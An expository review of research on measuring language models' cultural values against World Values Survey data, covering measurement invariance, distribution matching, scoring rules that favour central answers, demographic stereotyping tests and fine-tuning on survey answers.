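answer = starting point + slope × underlying value + error

Comparing countries' averages requires three kinds of invariance. Configural invariance requires that the same questions go together in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, where the slope is how strongly the answer changes with the value being measured. Scalar invariance adds the requirement of equal starting points, where the starting point is the place on the scale where people answer when the value is at zero.

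Suppose people in two countries disapprove of casual sex equally strongly, with an average of 5 on the underlying value and a slope of 1 in both. If the translation in one country describes more objectionable behavior, answers there may start a point higher and average 6, while answers in the other country average 5. The German and Arabic versions of the WVS item on casual sex differ in roughly this way. A model trained to reproduce both averages would reflect the translators' choices as well as people's values.

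José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the WVS value scales in 2016. According to Wightman and colleagues' summary, the scales lack even the configural and metric invariance needed for meaningful comparison, except among advanced post-industrial democracies. This is a problem for using the scales to measure how "Western" a model is, because that requires comparing rich democracies with countries such as Nigeria and Egypt.

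Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart replied the same year in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, arguing that an index of a country's values can be valid even if answers to its questions don't correlate among individuals in every country, as long as the index relates to other features of countries, such as their level of democracy, in the way theory predicts. This is a reasonable defense for a political scientist explaining why some countries are more democratic than others. It gives less support to a claim about a model's values, because a country-level correlation with democracy doesn't show that a particular answer reflects the same value in Lagos and in Stockholm.

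Values are somewhat more comparable across countries in European data. Wightman and colleagues cite Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) and Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011), who found metric invariance for the Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey. Metric invariance means that the slopes relating answers to the underlying values are equal across countries, so researchers can compare how values relate to age or education in different countries. It isn't enough to compare the countries' averages, which a country-average target requires.

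Researchers could avoid comparing countries by scoring a model on one question in one language against the people who answered it. The Nigerian average on abortion would then just summarize Nigerians' answers. But saying that a model that matches this average shares Nigerians' values would still assume that the question measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Tests on people from different countries cannot establish that.

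### What the average leaves open about a person

Even if all these measurement problems were solved and a country's average were exactly right, it could still mislead about most people there. In the country with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.5, only 31% of people are within one point of the average under the normal approximation.

A country's average may still be the best guess about a stranger from that country. Someone who doesn't know which of the two countries a person comes from should guess 5, and will have a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 2.69. Learning the country lowers that error by about 7%, to 2.5. A forecaster with no other information should use the country's average, but the improvement is small enough that a few facts about the person could easily matter more.

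A person who guesses someone's values from their nationality can revise the guess as the conversation goes on, but a model that keeps giving the country's average answer through rewording, translation and argument would be wrong about the same people every time.

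## The case for matching the spread of answers

Suppose everyone in one country answers 5 on a ten-point question, while people in another split evenly between 1 and 9. Both countries average 5, so a model that always answers 5 matches both averages, even though nobody in the divided country gives that answer. Some researchers want to keep the survey but instead test whether a model reproduces the share of people who give each answer, an approach known as distribution matching.

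One common score is the total variation distance. Researchers take the absolute difference between the model's share and the survey's share for each possible answer, add up the differences, and halve the total. A score of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the model and the people have no answer in common. The model that always answers 5 scores 0 for the unanimous country and 1 for the divided one.

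### How the idea developed

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early comparison of this kind in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the WVS and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. For each question, they compared the probability their model gave to each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. Their alignment score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, averaged over the questions.

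The model's answers were often far more concentrated than people's. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Naming a country brought the answers closer to that country's overall, but it could also move them too far. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42% called it acceptable. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model put 73.9% on "unacceptable" and 0.5% on "acceptable".

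Durmus and colleagues conceded in a footnote that pooling a country's respondents hides how much they vary. Their score still captures how opinion divides on each question, but not which people gave which answers.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "distributionally pluralistic" for a model that is as likely as a given population to give any particular response. They urged researchers to compare distributions instead of average responses, and argued that training a model toward an average preference treats human disagreement as noise. They particularly had in mind using models to simulate populations, for example to test a survey before paying people to take it.

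In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) applied the idea to everyday use, where people rarely state their nationality. They prompted models in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, using the language to represent the culture, and told them to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and report the responses. Another model labeled each imagined response as for or against. The alignment score was the rank correlation, across topics, between the shares of imagined and real people in favor.

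The best scores were only around 0.4, while the shares for most pairs of countries in the study correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that reproduced American opinion perfectly would probably have scored much higher on Denmark than any tested model did, so picking the wrong country can't be the whole problem. The models' shares also changed a lot when the researchers repeated a topic with a different prompt, and stability across prompts predicted alignment better than skill in the language did. Some of that link is almost automatic, because noisy shares can't correlate strongly with anything.

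A rank correlation is a weaker test than the definition by Sorensen and colleagues requires, because it checks only the order of the topics. A model that put support for three policies at 90%, 80% and 70% would get a perfect score even if the true figures were 50%, 40% and 30%. Reducing every question to for or against also makes it impossible to distinguish a country split between strong opposing views from one where most people hold mild views.

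### Why scoring single answers favors the center

Supporters of distribution matching also have a mathematical argument. Suppose 60% of a country answers yes to a question and 40% answers no, and a researcher compares a model's answer with that of a randomly chosen respondent. A model that always answers yes will match 60% of the time. A model that answers in the true proportions will match 52% of the time, because the probability that both answers are yes is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the probability that both are no is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

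The faithful model loses, and no compromise between the two does better than always answering yes. If the model answers yes with probability q, the chance of a match is:

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The model's expected score rises steadily with q, so the best choice is q = 1. The same reasoning works for any number of options, because moving probability from a less popular answer to the most popular one always raises the expected score.

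The best central answer depends on the score used. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the general rule that the mode (the most common answer) maximizes exact matches, the median minimizes the average absolute error, and the mean minimizes the average squared error. For example, if 40% of people answer 1 on a ten-point scale, 25% answer 4 and 35% answer 10, the mode is 1, the median is 4 and the mean is 4.9.

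| What the model does | Exact matches | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1, the mode | 40% | 3.90 | 30.60 |
| Always answers 4, the median | 25% | 3.30 | 16.20 |
| Always answers 4.9, the mean | 0% | 3.57 | 15.39 |
| Answers in the true proportions | 34.5% | 4.17 | 30.78 |

The model that represents the population perfectly has the largest error on both measures. Its squared error is exactly twice that of always answering with the mean, because its answers vary as much as the respondents' do.

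Scores of this kind are common. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) uses a "hard" score, which counts exact matches, and a "soft" score, which on ordered questions subtracts the absolute error as a share of the scale. Wightman and colleagues also measured absolute distance from individual respondents' answers, as did Wedgwood and colleagues on ordered questions. A model would do best on either team's measure by always giving the median answer.

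That is fine if the aim is to make the best single guess about a stranger. It becomes a problem when researchers treat a high score as evidence that a model represents a country's people, or when developers train a model to raise the score. Comparing averages doesn't penalize the faithful model in this way, because its answers would average 4.9 over many repetitions. But a model that answered 4.9 every time would score just as well.

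### Getting a distribution out of a model

A survey produces a distribution of answers because many people respond to it. A model is a single system, so researchers have to decide what counts as its distribution.

Researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works with any model and records what users would receive, but it is imprecise. With the twenty repetitions that Wightman and colleagues used, an estimate of a true share of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. They then kept only the most common answer, which discarded any spread the model had.

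Or they can read the model's token probabilities, the chances it assigns to each possible next piece of text, such as "A" or "B". For a model that answers immediately, these are the shares of each answer that repeated sampling would approach. But developers don't always make them available, and the probabilities are less informative about a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Finally, researchers can ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this method with using token probabilities and with asking the model to write thirty answers as if drawing people at random. They first tested the methods on a biased coin, giving the chance of heads in the prompt. Token probabilities badly misrepresented that chance, while the model's percentages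 and its strings of thirty flips came much closer.

They then asked models to reproduce particular groups' answers to American polls and international surveys, and their interest in books. The table gives the average total variation distance, where lower is better.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of thirty answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
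| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363. GPT-4's token probabilities did worse than that, which would suggest it knew nothing useful about these groups, but its stated percentages did much better. Putting everything on the most popular answer, which is the best strategy for exact matches, scored 0.712, far worse than any model.

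Meister and colleagues call the difference between the stated percentages and the thirty-answer strings a knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of the gap is sampling error, since even thirty draws from the true distribution would score 0.115. The models are more than two years old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The distinction still matters because a model can describe a divided country accurately and then answer as though everyone there agreed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated percentages because they performed best, but its results are therefore forecasts of what people would say and weak evidence of what the model says by default.

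Newer models still vary too little when they play individual people. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4, on ten countries and territories. They turned real respondents' answers to the cultural map's questions into descriptions, had the models answer other WVS questions as each person, and averaged the token probabilities. This method usually predicted country averages better than naming the country or describing people by age and education, with the largest gains in poorly represented countries such as Ghana. But the answers were still much less diverse than those of the real populations.

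The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities. Suppose a model puts 80% on 5 and 5% on each of the other options on a five-point scale, for an average of 4.5. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these shares to 50% and 12.5%, and the average falls to 3.75. So flattening also moves the average toward the middle. Abels and colleagues correct this by reweighting each option:

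new share of option k ∝ (old share)^(1/T) × exp(β × value of option k)

T is the temperature, and they choose β to restore the original average. They set T for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the spread of answers then came much closer to that of real people. This method is useful for simulating surveys, but it gives little evidence of what the models have learned, since the personas and the amount of spread both came from the survey.

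### What a matching distribution leaves open

A model can match a country's overall split of answers exactly and still be wrong about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the population and the model both split evenly on a question, so the total variation distance between them is 0. The population consists of two equal groups, one favoring an option by 80% to 20% and the other opposing it by the same margin, but the model swaps the two groups' answers. Its distance from each group is therefore 0.6.

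If the groups were young and old Nigerians, the model would predict that a student in Lagos thinks like her grandparents, and it would still receive a perfect national score. *Population Fidelity* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that this kind of error is common and that models can come close to a population's average answers without reproducing the range of views or how those views relate to people's demographic characteristics.

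Researchers can compare each group separately, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) does by building a real and a simulated distribution for every demographic subgroup. However, the groups soon become too small for a reliable comparison. Dividing 1,200 respondents by sex, three age bands, three levels of education and six regions gives 108 groups of about eleven people each. A share of 50% among eleven people has a standard error of 15 points, so even a large error by the model could go undetected.

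Even perfect figures for every group would not determine what a model should tell one person. Suppose 60% of Egyptians think divorce is justifiable in some situation and 40% do not. A model that matched this distribution in conversation would tell six in ten women, chosen at random, that their divorce was justifiable and the other four that it wasn't. People in a real population disagree with each other but mostly hold to their own views, whereas the model would contradict itself from one reply to the next.

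Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is often undesirable, and raise two further problems. A model that repeats opinions in proportion to their popularity will often repeat harmful ones if they are popular, and for a general product such as ChatGPT, it isn't clear whose distribution the model should match.

Another goal, suggested for advice, is Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the whole range of reasonable views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models, even a small one, to present several perspectives without calling on other models that speak for particular communities. A woman asking about her divorce would hear the main positions and the reasons for each. This seems much better suited to advice than drawing an opinion at random. But someone must decide which views are reasonable, and presenting them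 side by side can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one.

Like the country average, distribution matching has a target that goes out of date as opinions change, and it doesn't prevent stereotyping. A model that draws its guesses about the student in Lagos from the national distribution will vary them more than one that always uses the average, but it will still ignore what she has said about herself.

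### Dropping the country label

Some researchers conclude that the problem begins with the questionnaire and the national label. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls for "intentionally cultural evaluation", which examines the cultural assumptions behind every choice in a test, even when the test seems to have nothing to do with culture. In Korean professional life, for example, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. A model could match every Korean survey answer and still leave out this remark, making its email seem abrupt.

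They also object to treating one position as the view of a whole nation. Discussing gun control in terms of individual liberty is typically American, but many Americans put public safety first. They propose that the communities that use a system help choose the tasks and define a good response, but they don't test any of this in their position paper. Involving communities would probably uncover failures that outsiders miss, but members of a community disagree too, so the researchers would still have to decide whose judgment counts, or how to combine their judgments.

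The Re³Culture dataset puts some of these ideas into practice. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They screened participants for a sustained connection with the community, using language, residence, family background and self-described identity as well as nationality. Participants filled in value questionnaires, then chose realistic situations they considered important and distinctive in their culture. For each situation, they ranked the values at stake and wrote a response, once from their own perspective and once from what they thought was their community's.

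When two values mattered in a situation, a person's questionnaire answers predicted which one they ranked higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but much less weight in questions about personal life choices. Even a model that perfectly matched the spread of questionnaire answers might therefore be little help in predicting what the same people would want in a particular situation.

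The 53% figure probably understates the connection, because a language model sorted the values people named into the questionnaire's categories, and any mistakes it made would weaken the match. The figure is still low enough to cast doubt on the assumption that abstract survey answers carry over to advice.

Yao and colleagues found large differences within each community as well. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the distance between demographic groups in the same culture was 0.306, close to the 0.354 between cultures. This fits the earlier evidence that most variation in values lies within countries. Simulated participants varied less than real ones. In nearly all the cultures tested, the simulated participants were also closer to what people believed their community valued than to what those people valued themselves.

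Re³Culture doesn't fully avoid national labels, since its four communities are countries. Yao and colleagues also define alignment as matching the distribution of judgments within a community, so their proposal is better seen as a more careful form of distribution matching that uses situations instead of abstract questions. Because participants picked only situations they considered culturally distinctive, the collection may make the four cultures look more different than they are in ordinary life.

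The remaining option is to start from the individual. Abels and colleagues found that once a model had a description of a person's values, adding the person's nationality improved predictions only modestly, which suggests that nationality was mostly a proxy for more specific information. But few users will answer a values questionnaire before asking for help, and Yao and colleagues argue that a person's own preferences cannot settle questions that involve other people. If the student in Lagos asks how to tell her parents that she has left the church, her own values matter most, but good advice also depends on a fair estimate of what her parents are likely to think.

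## Do models fit groups by erasing differences between individuals?

To advise the student in Lagos well, a model has to account for how she differs from the groups she belongs to. Zhong and colleagues tested whether models do this and concluded that most do the opposite. When a prompt included a person's demographic profile, most models' answers became more accurate on average but also moved toward the middle of the person's group. They call this "alignment by stereotyping". The shift is real, but calling it stereotyping makes it seem easier to interpret than it is.

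### How the test works

The study uses 1,000 respondents from Wave 7 of the WVS and 55 questions, five on each of eleven topics. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions. In the no-profile condition, the model answered from its own perspective, so its answers were the same for every respondent. In the profile condition, the prompt listed the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the dialogue condition, the model instead read a conversation in which the person asked a chatbot for career or investment advice, then answered as that person.

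The alignment score, called "accuracy", is the Pearson correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own 55, averaged over people. It is high when the model's answers rise and fall with the person's across the questions. It doesn't measure how strongly the person feels, so a model that moved each of the person's answers halfway toward 5 would still score a perfect 1.

The homogenization rate measures the pull toward the group. For each attribute, such as a university education, the group's center is the median answer on each question among the people who share it. The rate is the share of people for whom:

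distance(model's answers, group center) < distance(person's answers, group center)

Suppose there are only two questions, the center is 5 on both, and the student answers 9 and 2. Her distance from the center is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A model that answers 6 and 5 for her is only 1 from the center, so she counts as homogenized. A model that answers 1 and 9 is 5.7 from the center, so she doesn't count, even though this model has her views backwards.

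As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another person from the same group. Either person is equally likely to be closer, so the baseline is about 50%.

A model could exceed 50% by giving moderate answers to everyone, whatever their group. To check for this, they ran a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels among respondents and recalculates the rate. They did this 10,000 times for each model and attribute. If the real rate was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, they concluded that the pull depended on the real groups.

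| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
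| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

The dialogue accuracies are averages over the two kinds of conversation. Profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models, and the same five passed the permutation test on all six attributes. In those five, the model's answers were closer to the group center than the person's own answers for between 55% and 83% of people.

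The gain in accuracy may not hold for other models. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) gave two open models the profiles of American WVS respondents. They found that accuracy did not clearly improve overall and in many cases fell significantly.

Even where profiles help, most of the accuracy doesn't depend on them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.599 while giving all 1,000 people identical answers, and the best score with a profile was only 0.617. Identical answers can score this well partly because people tend to agree about which questions to answer with high numbers. Some questions also have ten options and others four, so part of the correlation comes from the different scales, unless the researchers first converted the answers to a common scale, which their definition doesn't mention.

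In both the Llama and Qwen families, profiles made the larger models more accurate and the smaller ones less accurate. The larger models also had higher homogenization rates. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that larger models make better use of stereotypes. With only two families, it could equally mean that larger models are better at using any information they receive.

### Stereotype or sensible guess

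The study covers demographic groups in general but doesn't directly test national averages. Its profiles name a continent but not a country, although one published answer from the profile condition mentions Serbia, so some prompts may have included the country. If models do pull people toward the center of their age group or social class, they could plausibly do the same with nationality, but that would need a separate test.

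A bigger problem is the 50% baseline, which is the rate expected when one random member of a group stands in for another. There is no reason to expect a model that knows only someone's profile to answer like a random member. The guess with the smallest average absolute error is the group's median. A forecaster who knew only the group and always guessed the median would have a homogenization rate of nearly 100%, because almost nobody gives the median answer to all 55 questions.

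Giving the model more information about the person wouldn't lower the rate much. Suppose the answers to the 55 questions are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and the model always makes the best possible estimate. If its information explained half of the variation among people in the group, its answers, taken together, would be closer to the center than the person's own more than 99% of the time. If its information explained 80%, the figure would still be about 96%. Real answers are correlated, which would lower these numbers somewhat, but good prediction clearly produces a high rate.

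This also means a low rate can be a sign of error. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate with profiles, 28%, but was also the least accurate model. It hadn't preserved the differences between individuals, and Zhong and colleagues describe its behavior as consistent with random noise.

The permutation test doesn't settle the question either, because it shows that five models responded to the demographic labels, which a sensible forecaster would also do. The results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that much of the pull depends little on the particular group. Its rate was 69.4%, but it passed the test on only three of the six attributes, and by small margins, so shuffling the labels probably left the rate nearly as high.

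Reduced variety is also hard to interpret. For six of the models, the standard deviation of answers within a group was 0.49 to 0.75 times the human figure. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Hu and Collier's finding that attributes such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective labeling tasks. If the same were true of WVS answers, a careful forecaster using those attributes would give answers with only about √0.10, or 0.32, of the human standard deviation, and by that standard the models varied their answers too much.

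The distances between groups are better evidence of stereotyping. A careful forecaster would place people near their group's center, but would put the centers themselves in the right places. Zhong and colleagues compared the distances between the models' groups with those between the real ones. The distances were 77% too large for QwQ-32B, 46% for Qwen2.5-72B, and about 40% for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B. Careful forecasting cannot explain these errors. But GPT-5.1's distances were slightly too small, at 0.95 of the human figure, so its homogenization rate of 81% is weak evidence that it stereotypes.

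### What a conversation adds

Replacing profiles with dialogues lowered the homogenization rate in all seven models, and the average fell from 66.2% to 43.8%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short label triggers a stereotype, while a conversation gives the same facts along with evidence about the individual, such as the topics they raise and how they phrase things.

But GPT-5 played the user in these conversations and had only the demographic profile to work from, so it invented anything else it expressed, and those details weren't evidence about the real respondents. If it made a Serbian clerk sound impatient, for example, that would not show how the actual clerk had answered the WVS.

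The accuracy scores support this objection. Compared with the profile condition, accuracy fell in five models and barely changed in a sixth, when it should have risen if the conversations had helped the models distinguish individuals. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drops in homogenization. Their answers moved away from the group center without moving closer to the person's own, and both models were less accurate after reading a conversation than with no information about the person.

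The dialogues may also have contained more information than the profiles. In the published example, the profile lists "Europe", while the user in the dialogue mentions Serbia. A model that then gave typical Serbian answers would move away from the European center and score as less homogenizing, even if it were only applying a national stereotype and not responding to the individual.

The effect of conversation length differed by model. GPT-5.1's rate was 85% after one turn and 81% after three, then dropped to 24% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate declined more gradually, from 62% to 37%, and Qwen2.5-72B's stayed above 70% throughout. Most of the demographic words came in the first turn, so the later drops probably have little to do with the amount of demographic information. They may come from the invented details that accumulate as a conversation goes on.

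Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations from PRISM, a public collection of exchanges between people and chatbots. In three of the four models tested, the conversations moved answers significantly further from the group centers than profiles did. For GPT-5.1, the average distance was 1.78 with profiles and 1.98 with conversations. Because the test measured only distance from the center, it shows that real conversations make answers less typical, but not that they make them more like the user's.

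In a small follow-up, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 statements based on a person's real WVS answers along with the profile, and the homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They warn that the model may treat such statements as further demographic clues. But a model that used the statements well would also have a rate above 90%, and the researchers report no accuracy figures for this test that could distinguish the two explanations.

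### Using real evidence about a person

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the survey answers of 800 WVS respondents into statements. They showed a model up to 200 statements from one person, asked it to pick that person's position on other questions, and checked its choices against the person's actual answers.

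| What the prediction used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's own statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide, for everyone | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

GPT-4o scored only about three points higher when given two hundred facts about a person's values than when given her demographics, and it still did slightly worse than giving everyone the world's most popular answer. The last row shows that the facts contained much more useful information. That method finds the respondents who share the most answers with the person and predicts her answer by a vote among them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the method used tens of thousands of other people's answers that GPT-4o didn't have. But this is still better evidence of stereotyping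 than any homogenization rate, because GPT-4o was given evidence about the individual and gained little from it.

A more recent paper, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. The researchers built "digital twins" of Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average difference between the twin's and the person's answers, as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, versions given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and versions given no information about the person scored 0.734. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than the best version of GPT-4.1.

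The 500 answers did help with ranking people, raising the correlation between twins and people from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197. But a model can rank people correctly and still give the wrong answer for each of them. If one person rates her lack of control at 2 and another at 4, a model might answer 3 and 5, which keeps the order but is a point too high for both.

Peng and colleagues also report that the twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic versions (0.132 apart) than to those of the real people (0.252), and treat this as a sign of stereotyping. This is weak evidence on its own, because two good guesses about an unpredictable person will usually be closer to each other than to the person's actual answers.

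*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) used the setup closest to an ordinary conversation. Four older models read users' Facebook posts and filled in a personality questionnaire for them. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and the models often stayed near the middle of the scale for people with very high or very low scores. Posts may reveal little about personality, so a careful reader might not have done better.

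Models make some use of evidence about individuals, as Abels and colleagues showed using value descriptions. But the improvement for individuals has been small, so a model may still treat the student in Lagos as a typical Nigerian even after she tells it about herself.

### Playing the members of a group

The objection about sensible guessing is much weaker when researchers ask a model to simulate many different people, because the simulated people should disagree about as much as real people do.

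Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 American identities, based on race, gender, age and disability. In the summer of 2023, they asked open-ended questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today, and collected 100 responses per identity from people and from each model. On nearly every measure of diversity, all four models' responses scored lower than those of people with the same identity. When the researchers sorted the responses into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three.

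Even at a temperature of 1.4, where GPT-4 produced nonsense, its responses were less varied than people's on every measure except the number of distinct words and phrases.

Wang and colleagues expect such flattening within groups to persist because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text. That explanation is doubtful, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when a model reproduces the true proportions. If the answer is yes in 60% of texts and no in 40%, a model that gives yes a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.98. Later tuning, which teaches models to give answers that people like, is a more plausible cause, and Wang and colleagues suspect it in the GPT models.

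They also found that, for some groups, the models answered more like outsiders imitating the group than like its real members. To test this, they asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it. For the question about life in America, they made 24 comparisons per identity, applying six measures of similarity to each of four models. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. For example, when answering about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border properly. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

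These models are now old, but newer ones still understate differences within groups. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the profiles of American survey respondents, including their political party. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, produced the most extreme results. On the one survey it answered, the spread within each party was 41% of the real figure, while the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.2 times too large. Caution cannot explain this wider gap, just as it cannot explain the exaggerated group differences above.

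Bang and colleagues also show why more varied answers aren't necessarily better. They tried raising the temperature, telling a model that real people hold mixed views, and inventing life stories. These changes made opinions on unrelated issues less tightly linked, but mostly by making the answers more random. People tend to repeat their answers ten days later, but with these changes one model was only 33% to 59% as consistent as people were. Such randomness could partly explain the lower homogenization rates after a conversation, since the rate falls whenever answers become more scattered.

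### Whether a group shares one set of answers

Stereotyping a person matters less if nearly everyone in her group agrees. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in anthropology in 1986 to estimate, without an answer key, whether a group shares one set of answers.

The method starts by correlating each person's answers with everyone else's. It then looks for the single pattern that best accounts for these correlations and calculates how much of the variance that pattern explains. If n people all correlate with each other at r, the share is:

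[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For 1,000 people whose answers correlate at 0.3, this share is about 0.30. A high share suggests a common set of answers. Each person then gets a "competence" score for how closely their answers follow the shared pattern, and the group's consensus answer is an average that gives more weight to people with higher scores. The score measures agreement with the group, so a well-informed dissenter would score low.

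Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the method to WVS answers from ten countries on twelve topics. Five of the countries, such as Malaysia and Peru, are ethnically diverse, and five, such as Japan and Greece, are less so. For each country, they asked ten models, in six wordings each, how someone from there would answer, and treated the 60 sets of answers as 60 respondents. The table shows how often the models' consensus answer matched the people's, and how much larger the explained share was among the models than among the people.

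| Topic | Match, diverse countries | Match, less diverse | Extra agreement, diverse | Extra agreement, less diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.167 | +0.176 |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.228 | +0.121 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.202 | +0.150 |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% | +0.139 | +0.082 |
| Ethical values | 34% | 50% | −0.101 | −0.216 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.031 | −0.305 |

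The models agreed with each other more than the people did on eight of the twelve topics in both sets of countries. They mostly agreed on the right answers about religion and corruption, but the answers they agreed on about science and economics were usually wrong. They agreed less than the people did on happiness and ethics.

Some of these differences come from the questions. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions ten, so it is harder to match a science answer exactly. The happiness questions ask how often a family has gone without food, medicine or shelter. Most people in Japan or the Netherlands presumably answer "never", so their strong agreement reflects living conditions more than shared values.

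A more serious problem is that the 60 respondents are ten models, half of them from the Qwen family, rather than simulated Japanese or Peruvians. Each model gives its most likely answer to a question about "someone" from a country. Ten perfect forecasters would all give the same answer, and Pothugunta and Lalor would record this as exaggerated consensus. Their results show where models agree about a country, but not whether any one model represents the people there as all alike.

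The method may be more useful when applied to the human answers. Before training a model on a country's average, developers could use it to check whether people there share an answer on a given topic. They would first need to adjust the calculation, because it doesn't distinguish people who follow the common pattern from people who follow its reverse. Two camps that gave opposite answers to every question would appear to agree completely, and the consensus answer would be the midpoint between them, which neither camp holds.

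## What training on survey answers teaches a model

Researchers who train models on survey answers claim that a fairly small amount of this training brings a model closer to the culture the answers come from. Alignment scores usually rise, but the score alone rarely shows whether a model trained on Nigerian answers has learned something about Nigerians or only how people in general tend to answer surveys.

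### Early gains from fifty questions

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 for each of nine cultures, which they defined by language. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They picked 50 WVS questions on topics such as religion, migration and science, and had GPT-4 reword them to produce more examples. Each version cost about $6.

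Each version of the model learned one answer per question. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the Arabic version learned "strongly agree" and the English version "disagree". For Arabic, the researchers averaged the answers of Jordan and Iraq, so the training data contained no answers from individual Jordanians who disagreed. Some of the rewordings were also poor, such as one that turned the goal of making one's parents proud into a hope "to bring vanity to my parents".

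The trained versions scored 8.1% higher on average than GPT-3.5 on 59 public data sets, most of which are for detecting offensive, hateful or biased text. This result is useful, but the tests don't compare the model with survey answers, and they include spam detection, which has little to do with values.

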